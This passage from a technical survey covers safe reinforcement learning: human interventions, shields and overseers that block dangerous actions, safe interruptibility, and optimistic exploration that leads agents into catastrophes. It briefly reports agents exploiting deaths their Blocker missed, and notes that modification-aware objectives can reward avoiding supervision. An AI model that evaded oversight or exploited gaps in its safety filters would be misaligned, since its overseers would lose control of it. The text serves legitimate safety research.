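This shows how quickly corrections can teach a skill, but the tests were too short to reveal rare failures. The robots assembled the complete shelf in ten out of ten trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Luo and colleagues also relied on a separate controller to limit the robot's movements, so that even random actions would be safe. In one task, the robot had to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Live corrections would have been impractical there, so they used 30 recorded demonstrations instead. They advise against long interventions that end in success because these inflate the robot's value estimates, a problem discussed in the next section.

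Newer work automates most of the operator's job. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take over when the robot's estimated value stops rising for a while. The model then guides the robot towards a good state that followed an earlier intervention in a similar situation. Across five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 test episodes per task, this difference could easily be due to chance. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains the intervening model alongside the robot's policy and keeps the human as a safety backstop.

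According to Deng and colleagues, most of the human effort in this kind of training goes into safe attempts that make no progress. Intervening in those attempts serves a different purpose from HIRL's. A monitor that reacts to stalled progress would not intervene on the shortcut, where the agent makes excellent progress on 9,999 trips out of 10,000. The method saves human labour on the common problem of getting stuck, but collecting rare catastrophic examples takes as much labour as before.

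Other recent work shows a similar shift in why people intervene. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight experienced operators supervise simulated robots on three tasks, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by an estimate of how much each action helped with the task. The same people might be more reliable at preventing an obvious accident. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has operators leave a robot alone after a severe deviation until the episode times out, and give a full demonstration only after five failed episodes in a row. This helps the robot explore, but it is acceptable only because fixed safety limits already prevent serious damage.

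### When people intervene, and what they leave open

Operators who supervise at normal speed have a harder job than the HIRL overseers, who saw each proposed action in a slowed-down game before it took effect. *MILE* (2025) points out that a person supervising a robot has to act before seeing what the robot will do, and so has to guess. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and people are more likely to intervene than they would be if the object were less fragile. So the decision to intervene carries some information about how bad the outcome would be, which a fixed penalty per intervention discards. But a supervisor who has watched a robot behave well for months may expect it to stop in time and react too late.

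*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) lets the robot, rather than the human, decide when it needs help. This resembles the selective oversight Saunders and colleagues proposed, and it reduced the number of demonstrations required. In some of the experiments, the expert was a trained policy that the researchers could query at any time, which is much easier than keeping a person alert for a rare request.

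Data from takeovers also tend to start too late. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) studies driving models that learn from the moments when an expert takes control, which provide examples of dangerous situations without real accidents. But a model trained only on what happens after the takeover learns to recover from danger but does little to avoid it. The paper's method therefore also trains the model on the period before each takeover and lets it practise in reconstructions of the scene. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses a different weakness, forgetting, by replaying takeovers and other worrying moments more often than routine driving. This should help as long as some takeovers have occurred.

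*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses another problem with rare interventions. If they are the only signal, many useless policies can avoid them. Only the best policy avoids all interventions when a supervisor objects to every action except the best one, but a huge number of policies do when the supervisor objects to just one action in one state. In one of the paper's tests, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

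Pronovost and colleagues fixed this by also penalising the agent for departing from an earlier policy that was already partly suited to the task. The lander then touched down successfully, and the method worked better than pure avoidance when interventions were rare. It still needs some interventions to show the agent what to avoid. If the earlier policy takes the shortcut and the supervisor has never intervened to stop it, the agent will keep taking it.

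## What an agent learns when its dangerous actions are blocked

An overseer or a Blocker protects the environment only while it is working. If it stops, the agent acts on its own estimates, which depend on what the training program recorded each time it replaced a dangerous action with a safe one. With some common ways of recording these replacements, the agent learns nothing about harm.

### Four designs for the shortcut example

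Suppose an overseer steers a Q-learning agent onto the safe route every time it proposes the shortcut. The program could credit the resulting reward of 0 to the shortcut, which the agent proposed, or to the safe route, which it took. A third design adds a penalty. In a fourth, the overseer lets the agent use the shortcut and steps in only when a catastrophe is about to happen, which is once in 10,000 uses.

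An agent that values the shortcut at Q and the safe route at 0 has an implied harm weight of 10,000 × (1 − Q).

| What the program records | Value estimate for the shortcut | Harm weight | Choice after the overseer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe outcome, credited to the safe route | Its starting value | Arbitrary | Depends on the starting value |
| The safe outcome, credited to the shortcut | 0 | 10,000 | Indifferent |
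| A penalty of 4 at every block, credited to the shortcut | −4 | 50,000 | Safe route |
| A rescue at the last moment, without a penalty | About +1 | About 0 | Shortcut |

Crediting the safe route is accurate, because the agent took that route. But if the estimates are stored in a table, the shortcut's estimate then never changes from the value the designer set before training. A neural network would estimate the shortcut's value from similar actions, so if the agent has driven many harmless roads that each gave a reward of 1, the estimate will probably be near 1.

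Crediting the shortcut with the safe outcome makes the two routes look identical to the agent. The harm weight of 10,000 is a by-product of the arithmetic and would be the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse. It also doesn't last if the agent keeps learning after the overseer leaves. With a step size of 0.1, the first harmless trip by the shortcut raises the shortcut's estimated value from 0 to 0.1, and the agent prefers it from then on.

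If the agent is penalized at every block, any positive penalty is enough to make it choose the safe route here, but getting the weight right is harder. The correct penalty is 4, which is the expected harm of 5 minus the forgone reward of 1. A designer who used the full harm of 50,000 would produce a harm weight of about 500 million. To choose 4, the designer must already know the probability and size of the catastrophe, so the weight comes from the designer and not from the agent's experience. The agent has also never collected the shortcut's reward, so if that reward rose to 10, the agent's estimate would still be −4, although the shortcut would be worth 10 − 5 = 5.

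The last-moment design works very differently. On 9,999 trips out of 10,000 nothing happens and the agent gets its reward of 1. On the remaining trip the overseer brakes in time, and the agent still arrives and gets 1. Every trip has paid 1, so the agent learns that the shortcut is worth 1. With a penalty c for each rescue, the estimate becomes

Q = 1 − c/10,000

The estimate is negative only if the penalty c exceeds 10,000. A penalty of 100 would be more than enough if the overseer blocked every proposal, but here it lowers the estimate only to 0.99. To bring the estimate to its correct value of −4, c must be 50,000, the full harm of a catastrophe that did not happen. The right penalty therefore depends on when the overseer steps in, and it can differ by a factor of more than 10,000 for the same danger.

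Even with the correct penalty for blocked actions, the sampling problem described earlier remains, because blocks are as rare as the catastrophes they prevent. The only improvement is that the agent can learn about the danger without anyone getting hurt.

All of these designs except the last-moment one without a penalty correspond to options in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues. The survey covers methods that check each action against a model before the agent takes it, and it tabulates 17 general-purpose ones that replace or adjust an unsafe proposal. Five credit the outcome to the proposed action without a penalty, six add a penalty, and two credit the executed action. The remaining four use a special algorithm, block only after training or have no entry.

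The learning algorithm can influence whether a designer stores the proposed action or the executed one. Q-learning can learn from actions that its policy did not choose, so it can use the executed action. Algorithms such as PPO expect data from their current policy, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) requires them to store the proposed action. Without a penalty, the blocked action then receives the same reward as its safe replacement. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training in their experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, though these experiments kept the safety check on.

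### The policy's choice and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt built a general model of this situation, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This equals the policy's own probability of choosing a unless something modifies the agent's actions. With an overseer, it is the probability of a after any replacements. The same function can describe the effects of a worn-out motor, random exploratory moves or errors from compressing a policy to fit smaller hardware.

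Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own rule the virtual policy and the behaviour that results the empirical policy. In an ordinary task the two are the same, and standard algorithms all aim at the same best policy. Once they differ, the algorithms separate, because each fills in the value of the next state differently:

- Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent could execute it.
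- Virtual Sarsa uses the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent really executes next.
- Direct reward maximisation, which includes evolution strategies, has no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

Suppose the shortcut agent starts each day at a depot, where it can stay for a reward of 0.5 or drive to the junction for a reward of 0. At the junction it chooses between the shortcut and the safe route. It used the shortcut a few hundred times without an accident before the overseer arrived, so it values the shortcut at 1. The overseer now replaces every attempt at the shortcut with the safe route, credits the reward to the safe route and gives no penalty. Future rewards are not discounted.

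| Algorithm | Value of driving to the junction | Choice at the depot | Proposal at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | Drive | Shortcut |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | Drive | Shortcut |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0 | Stay | Shortcut |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0 | Stay | Either |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa behave as if the overseer did not exist. Empirical Sarsa takes later interventions into account but ignores one that affects its present choice, so it stays at the depot yet would still propose the shortcut if placed at the junction. Direct reward maximisation accounts for both kinds of intervention, so it has no preference at the junction, where either proposal leads to the safe route. None of the four has learned that the shortcut is dangerous, and the first three would take it as soon as the overseer left.

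Researchers previously explained such differences by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores interventions.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the true values of the unmodified environment if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The shortcut's true value is −4. An agent trained under supervision would then have the right harm weight when the supervision ended.

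But the condition counts only executed actions, not proposals that the overseer replaces. Langlois and Everitt note that random exploration, which would usually satisfy the condition in an ordinary task, doesn't guarantee it here. They don't apply the point to catastrophes, but it follows that with a perfect overseer, the condition fails for exactly the catastrophic actions. The agent executes every harmless action often enough to learn its value, but never executes the catastrophic ones, whose values matter most. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't cover the agent's estimates of those values.

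### Safely interruptible agents

The theorem generalises work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They consider a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a human has to shut it down and carry it in. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of the task will learn to stay inside, although its designer wanted it to go out.

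An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. In Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition, when an operator calls for an interruption, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. A small change, used in a variant called virtual Sarsa, makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The variant updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

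One condition is that θ stays below 1 and only approaches it over time, because an agent that always obeys may never explore enough. So the agent must sometimes carry on after the operator has pressed the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, gives the same reason for keeping θ below 1.

One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that state. Suppose the operator presses the button on every visit to the junction. Once a harmless trip has made the agent prefer the shortcut, it gets through on about 2√n of its first n visits. It would need around 25 million visits to use the shortcut 10,000 times, and by then it would have caused one catastrophe on average. The agent in the proof therefore still has to cause catastrophes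 to learn about the danger, but they are spread over a much longer time.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which an irreparable catastrophe would prevent. Orseau and Armstrong have a result without this assumption, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The result compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from wherever the agent has ended up, so a catastrophe it has already caused does not count against it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible.

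Safe interruptibility was meant for a different problem, where the reward function is correct but interruptions distort what the agent learns from it. When an overseer blocks dangerous actions, the agent must also learn how bad the blocked outcomes are. An algorithm that completely ignores the overseer's interventions loses its only evidence of the danger.

### Damage to the agent itself

An algorithm that ignores an overseer's changes to its actions also ignores changes from other sources. Langlois and Everitt showed this with a version of Whisky-Gold, a small grid world that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. An agent walks to a goal and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way for a small reward. After drinking it, the agent is likely to move at random on each later step, which makes the goal harder to reach, so the best policy is to walk around the bottle.

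After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided it. Q-learning values every state as if the agent could take the best action from there. It therefore estimates that a drunk agent can still walk straight to the goal and that drinking does no harm. The agent experiences the damage repeatedly but gives it no weight, so this failure differs from one caused by a catastrophe that never happens in training.

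The algorithms that avoided the whisky have a drawback of their own, since objectives that take modifications into account can also reward avoiding supervision.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could sometimes get the better behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the program stores. If it stores the action that a drunk agent tried to take, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. When an overseer intervenes, the program would store the executed action instead. This works only if the way an action is modified depends on nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state, and someone must tell the program which modifications are damage and which are supervision.

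### Agents after the overseer has gone

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) directly tested what agents had learned behind a shield, a program that uses a model of the environment to block dangerous actions. The agents played two-player Snake, in which each player tries to collect its own apples first or cut off the other. The shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next several moves. One agent trained without the shield, one trained behind it with no penalty, and two trained behind it and received −100 for each blocked action. The reward for losing a game was also −100. The results below are for agents whose reward function encouraged risk-taking.

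| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without the shield | Wins in 1,000 games with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for each block | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for each block | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents had earned more reward during training, and with the shield on, all four agents won about equally often. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one did best by a wide margin, because the others had learned to rely on the shield to prevent collisions.

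The penalty recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield penalises moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, and the agent may find it harder to connect those moves with the danger than to learn from an actual crash. The penalty for a blocked move was also as large as the penalty for losing a game, however small the risk, so the agent could learn little from it about how dangerous each move was.

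The agent without a shield learned caution by crashing many times. The test therefore clearly demonstrates dependence on a shield, but it doesn't justify training without one when a single crash is a catastrophe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested removing a shield, which blocks forbidden actions, suddenly or gradually. In six grid tasks, agents had to reach a goal or catch an opponent without entering forbidden states. They trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. In two of the conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched off at once or blocked forbidden actions with a probability that gradually fell to zero.

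| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

These figures are averages over the six tasks. Even agents that suddenly lost their shield did better than those that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. This is probably because rewards were scarce in these tasks. Agents without a shield often failed before reaching a goal, while shielded agents found a good route early and kept using it afterwards.

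Gradually withdrawing the shield gave the most encouraging result, since 27 violations were enough to teach agents to be almost safe without it, though 27 would be far too many if each were a real catastrophe. The shield still blocks most forbidden actions but lets a few through, so the agent experiences their consequences. This is the same compromise as keeping θ below 1. It depends on forbidden actions usually doing visible harm soon after the agent takes them. On the shortcut, the first few hundred unblocked trips would almost certainly all earn a reward of 1, so a gradual withdrawal would teach the agent to prefer the shortcut.

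### Leaving the protection on

Many engineers avoid the problem by keeping the protection in place after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on its safety filter and perform badly without it, but says this is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this approach with a proof that safety and task performance can be learned separately. Its filter keeps the agent within a safe set of states, and the agent learns the best policy for the task inside that set, then uses the same filter in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because its robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

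In *FAITH* (2026), the filter learns to keep the robot safe, and the task policy learns only to earn reward, with no safety term in its objective. The policy may therefore give harm zero weight by design. That is reasonable if engineers can specify the robot's dangers in advance and the filter will always be there. *FAITH* also notes that its main equivalence result assumes a perfect filter, while the filter it trains is only an approximation.

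The weight the policy itself puts on harm matters when the filter makes a mistake. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the policy proposes a dangerous action at every opportunity, one gets through every 1,000 opportunities. If the policy has learned caution and proposes one only 1% of the time, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000, provided the policy and the filter fail independently. They may not, because a policy that earns more reward from dangerous actions will learn to favour the situations where the filter fails to stop them. The Road Runner agent did this when it gained points from the deaths its Blocker missed. A policy trained entirely behind a good filter also has little experience of those situations, so its estimates there will depend on their initial values and on how it explores.

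## Optimism under uncertainty and untested catastrophic actions

Many exploration rules give untested actions a high value. Optimism under uncertainty treats an untested action as if it were as good as the evidence allows, so an action with no evidence against it gets the highest possible value. The agent then tries the action and lowers the value if the result is worse. This is an efficient way to learn when every bad result is tolerable.

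An optimistic agent prefers the options it knows least about, even if their rewards never vary. This differs from risk-seeking, where an agent prefers options whose rewards vary a lot, even when it knows the odds exactly.

### Upper confidence bounds

The best-known optimistic rule, UCB1, applies when an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, called arms. It gives each arm a score, the upper confidence bound, and picks the arm with the highest one:

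score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far, and n is the number of times the agent has tried this arm. The second term is the exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the agent tries the arm and grows slowly while the agent chooses others. An untried arm has an infinite bonus, so the agent starts by trying every arm once.

Suppose that in 1,000 choices, the agent has tried one arm 990 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.3. The first arm gets a bonus of 0.12 and scores about 0.92. The second gets a bonus of 1.18 and scores about 1.48, so the agent chooses it despite its much lower average reward.

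UCB1's bonus depends on the number of tries, not on how much the rewards vary. Suppose one arm pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip and another always pays 0.5. After 980 tries of the first and 20 of the second, with both averages at 0.5, their scores are 0.62 and 1.33. UCB1 picks the arm that never varies, while a risk-seeking agent that knew the odds would pick the coin flip.

The formula comes from a limit on the probability of sampling error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true mean exceeds its observed average by more than u after n tries is at most e^(−2nu²). Setting u equal to the bonus limits this chance to 1/t⁴, which is one in a trillion at t = 1,000, so the true mean is almost certainly no higher than the score.

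For an arm that always causes a catastrophe, n is the number of catastrophes so far, so the bonus is largest when the agent has caused the fewest. Suppose the training program compresses rewards so that the catastrophe gets 0 and an ordinary success gets 1. By its millionth choice, the agent will have caused about 28 catastrophes, because √(2 ln 1,000,000 / n) stays above 1 until n reaches 28. The agent will never stop choosing the arm completely, because ln t keeps growing. If an overseer blocks the arm and the program counts only executed actions, the bonus keeps rising, because n stays the same while t increases.

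The problem remains if the designer keeps the catastrophe at its real size, because the limit on sampling error then requires multiplying the bonus by the range of possible rewards, which is 50,000 for the shortcut. The bonus would not fall below 4, the true difference in value between the two routes, until the agent had used the shortcut about 7 billion times and caused about 700,000 catastrophes. With rules that also measure how much rewards vary, the agent would need a little over a million uses, including more than a hundred catastrophes. If the designer left the bonus at its original size, the agent would stop using the shortcut after causing its first catastrophe.

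### R-MAX and optimistic starting values

Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-MAX* (2002) applied optimism to tasks with many states. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward. It follows the best policy for this model and corrects the model from what it observes. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this as adding a bonus equal to the maximum reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well enough.

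Because the agent plans ahead with its model, it can travel a long way to try an untested action. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step where it is, the maximum reward per step is 1, and γ is 0.99. Staying is worth 50, while the model assigns an unexplored area a value of 100. The agent would walk up to 68 steps without reward to get there. If the area contains a lever that destroys the building, the model assigns that lever the same value as any other untested lever.

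R-MAX can also stop exploring too early to detect a rare catastrophe. If the agent treated an action as known after 50 uses, it would finish testing the shortcut without a catastrophe 99.5% of the time and would then model the shortcut as harmless. An optimistic agent therefore learns which actions always cause a catastrophe by causing one, and it usually fails to detect the risk in actions that rarely do.

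Q-learning can explore optimistically without a model if its starting estimates are higher than any real reward. Suppose an agent has ten actions, nine of which give a reward of 1 while the tenth causes a catastrophe. All ten estimates start at 5, the step size is 0.1, and the agent always picks the highest estimate. Trying an ordinary action lowers its estimate to 4.6, so the agent moves on to one that is still at 5 and causes the catastrophe within ten choices. If the estimates started at 0 instead, the first ordinary action would rise to 0.1 and the agent would repeat it indefinitely. It would cause the catastrophe only if it picked that action first, but it would also never find a better action if there were one.

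### Novelty bonuses in deep learning

In large tasks an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so visit counts are of little use. Designers can instead add a bonus to the task reward when a state seems unfamiliar. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on states the agent visits. The second network's errors are small for familiar kinds of states and large for new ones, so their size can serve as the bonus.

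A simpler bonus rewards the agent for failing to predict what happens next, but this can lead it to seek out randomness. Such an agent could keep watching television static, which it can never predict. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found an agent of this kind moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could not predict whether it would cross the boundary. The agent scored 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation and 4,753 for an average human.

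Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that count-based bonuses can have the same problem. They imagine a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, an agent chooses between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display running that shows random digits and colours according to a known rule. Agents that maximise a standard count-based bonus over at least 64 steps choose the display, as do agents rewarded for surprise. The display offers more variety, but they learn nothing from it. Some rewards for changes in belief avoid this mistake when there are finitely many possibilities. But even a perfect measure of information doesn't account for the harm an agent may do to get that information.

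Burda and colleagues observed behavior closer to an attraction to danger. Once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest this may be because such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They did not run a controlled test of this explanation, but it fits the way the exploration bonus works.

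They had also removed one source of caution by counting the future bonus past "game over" in their main experiments, because an agent that lost all of it at each death might avoid difficult manoeuvres. The future task reward still ended with the game.

Curiosity can also lead agents to avoid death, even when they have no task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that an episode had ended. Death was therefore a transition like any other, but the agents still avoided dying in the games because it returned them to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, for example, losing restored the familiar wall of bricks, while continuing to play produced new patterns.

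This is good evidence that novelty bonuses do not always make agents reckless. But the agent was cautious because it was reset to a familiar state. A catastrophe that left the agent in an unfamiliar state could instead earn it a large bonus.

A bonus can also outweigh harm that the agent has valued correctly. An agent that correctly values the shortcut at −4 will still take it if the bonus for doing so exceeds 4. An observer who did not know about the bonus would infer a harm weight below 10,000, even though the agent's value estimate reflects the full 50,000.

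### Guarantees that count a catastrophe as one bad round

Optimistic algorithms are popular partly because of their regret guarantees. Regret is how much less reward the agent collected than it could have by acting as well as possible throughout. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

Plaut and colleagues point out that this aim implicitly assumes there are no catastrophes. An agent can keep making harmful mistakes as long as they become so rare that their effect on the average vanishes. The UCB1 agent that caused 28 catastrophes in its first million choices has an average regret of 0.000028 per choice, which is excellent by this standard. Even if a catastrophe is counted at its full size of 50,000, one in a billion steps adds only 0.00005 to the average.

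In tasks without lasting consequences, theorists rule out catastrophes by assuming that rewards are bounded, so one choice can do only limited harm. In tasks with changing states, they also assume resets or ergodicity, as described earlier. Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism effectively relies on later gains making up for early mistakes. A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving more carefully afterwards.

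Liaw and Plaut drop the assumption of bounded rewards. In their model, an agent sees a new input on each round and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or acts. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss, though the loss can grow only gradually as inputs become less familiar. They prove that if the average distance of inputs from the familiar case is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always acts on the first round has infinite expected regret, however well it performs later.

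An infinite average is an extreme condition, and real harms may have a limit. If they do, the first round would have finite expected regret, and the usual guarantees could apply again. But those guarantees would still allow the agent to cause the worst possible harm while it learned.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker guarantee than low regret, leads to disaster. Regret compares an agent with the best it could have done from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Orseau and Armstrong's result for an idealised agent uses the same lenient comparison.

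Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The agent has a single, unending run, with no resets.
2. It is asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
3. The real environment satisfies the "No Heaven" assumption, which means that no course of action leads towards near-maximal rewards forever.
4. Destruction stays within reach. The agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation from which a fixed sequence of choices would destroy it with at least some probability ε.

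Cohen and colleagues derive the "Try Everything" lemma from the second and third premises. It states that if a situation keeps recurring, the agent will try every computable course of action from it infinitely often. To see why, suppose the agent tries something five times and never again. Its experience also fits an imaginary environment identical to the real one, except that a sixth try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the best value in the imaginary environment is 1. But because the agent never makes the sixth try, it receives the same rewards in both environments, and the No Heaven assumption keeps their value short of 1. The agent therefore falls short of the best value in the imaginary environment forever, which contradicts the second premise.

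By the fourth premise, each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, so the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, its chance of surviving 100,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the premise fails because the agent has permanently lost the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have that ability.

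The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already receives maximal reward forever has nothing to gain from exploring. The assumption allows occasional but not permanent maximal reward, which is a mild restriction for most realistic tasks. All the asymptotically optimal agents known when Cohen and colleagues wrote would try everything even without the assumption.

The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, so it covers catastrophes that harm other people but leave the agent intact. The agent will eventually either cause such a catastrophe or lose the ability to cause it. For agents that only have to be optimal on average over time, the result is slightly weaker, in that either the event happens or the agent stops getting regular opportunities to cause it.

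Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps.

The theorem does not cover UCB1 and R-MAX, because their guarantees apply to much narrower classes of tasks. UCB1 still tries every arm infinitely often in its own setting, because the ln t term in its exploration bonus grows without bound. R-MAX stops testing an action once it has enough data.

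### Ways to avoid the conclusion

Resets remove the first premise, because an agent that destroys itself in training can start again, so it can try everything and still finish training. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares learning algorithms as a growing part of the environment becomes impossible to escape. Agents with resets kept learning steadily, while those without them increasingly ended up trapped, including agents designed for safety and others that learned how to return to their starting position. One algorithm that planned with a learned model eventually found a safe way across the dangerous area, but it too fell into the trap while exploring.

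Exploring in a simulator avoids real harm, but the agent must then stop exploring when it leaves the simulator. An agent that remained asymptotically optimal could not rely on the simulator's results, because the real world might differ from the simulator on the next try. If the agent does stop exploring, its caution depends on whether the simulator included the catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues compare safe training to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's mistakes recoverable and hope the child will later be able to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

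A third option is to give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI maximises expected reward under its beliefs, so it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward will never change to 1. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is better than the certain 0.5. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the chance that the reward will ever change to 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops.

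The same reasoning can stop an agent from trying an action even once. Suppose an untested action would either add 1 to every future reward, worth 100 in total at γ = 0.99, or cause a catastrophe worth −50,000. An agent that maximises expected reward would try it only if it put the probability of catastrophe below about 0.2%. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about all capable agents, because the theorem shows that one particular goal is unsafe, and an agent can perform well without that goal. But the agent needs a reasonable estimate of the catastrophe's probability before it has seen one, and a learner that starts from nothing can't get that estimate from experience.

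Good prior knowledge can protect an agent from untested catastrophic actions while still allowing some optimism. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious backup policy and explores optimistically inside a learned model. In the real environment, the backup policy takes over if the harm so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future harm reaches a set budget. In the model, the episode ends at that point with a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would get, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can safely do better.

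Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof requires a backup policy that is already safe, a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable, and resets between episodes. It also assumes that small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in harm, which may not hold near an abrupt danger. Ignoring discounting, if each catastrophe counted as 1 unit of harm, a budget of 0.01 would still allow a 1% chance of catastrophe per episode. If the true harm of a catastrophe were 50,000 units, the expected harm would be 500 units per episode.

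*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a stricter limit, allowing its agent to enter only states certified as safe using pessimistic estimates. The paper proves that exploration ends after a finite number of steps with a policy that is nearly optimal among those that stay within the safe area. The agent can stop exploring because it gives up whatever lies outside that area.

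### Exploration in language-model training

*Count Counts* (2025) explains that classical exploration bonuses are hard to use in language-model training because responses vary in length and the number of possible actions is enormous. Most methods therefore explore in simpler, less directed ways, such as rewarding entropy, which keeps the model's choices more random. A model trained this way samples from its own probabilities and, unlike UCB1, does not have to try every action. If it gives a destructive command a probability of 1 in 10 million per step, it has only about a 10% chance of issuing that command at least once in a million steps.

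Researchers are now developing more directed bonuses. *Count Counts* trains a network to estimate how often the model has visited a state. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) derives a bonus from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *CDE* (2025) rewards responses that the model considered improbable. These methods bring language-model training closer to the classical problem, but UCB1 can select an untried action directly. A language model that learns from its own responses usually has to produce an unusual one by chance before a bonus can make it more likely.

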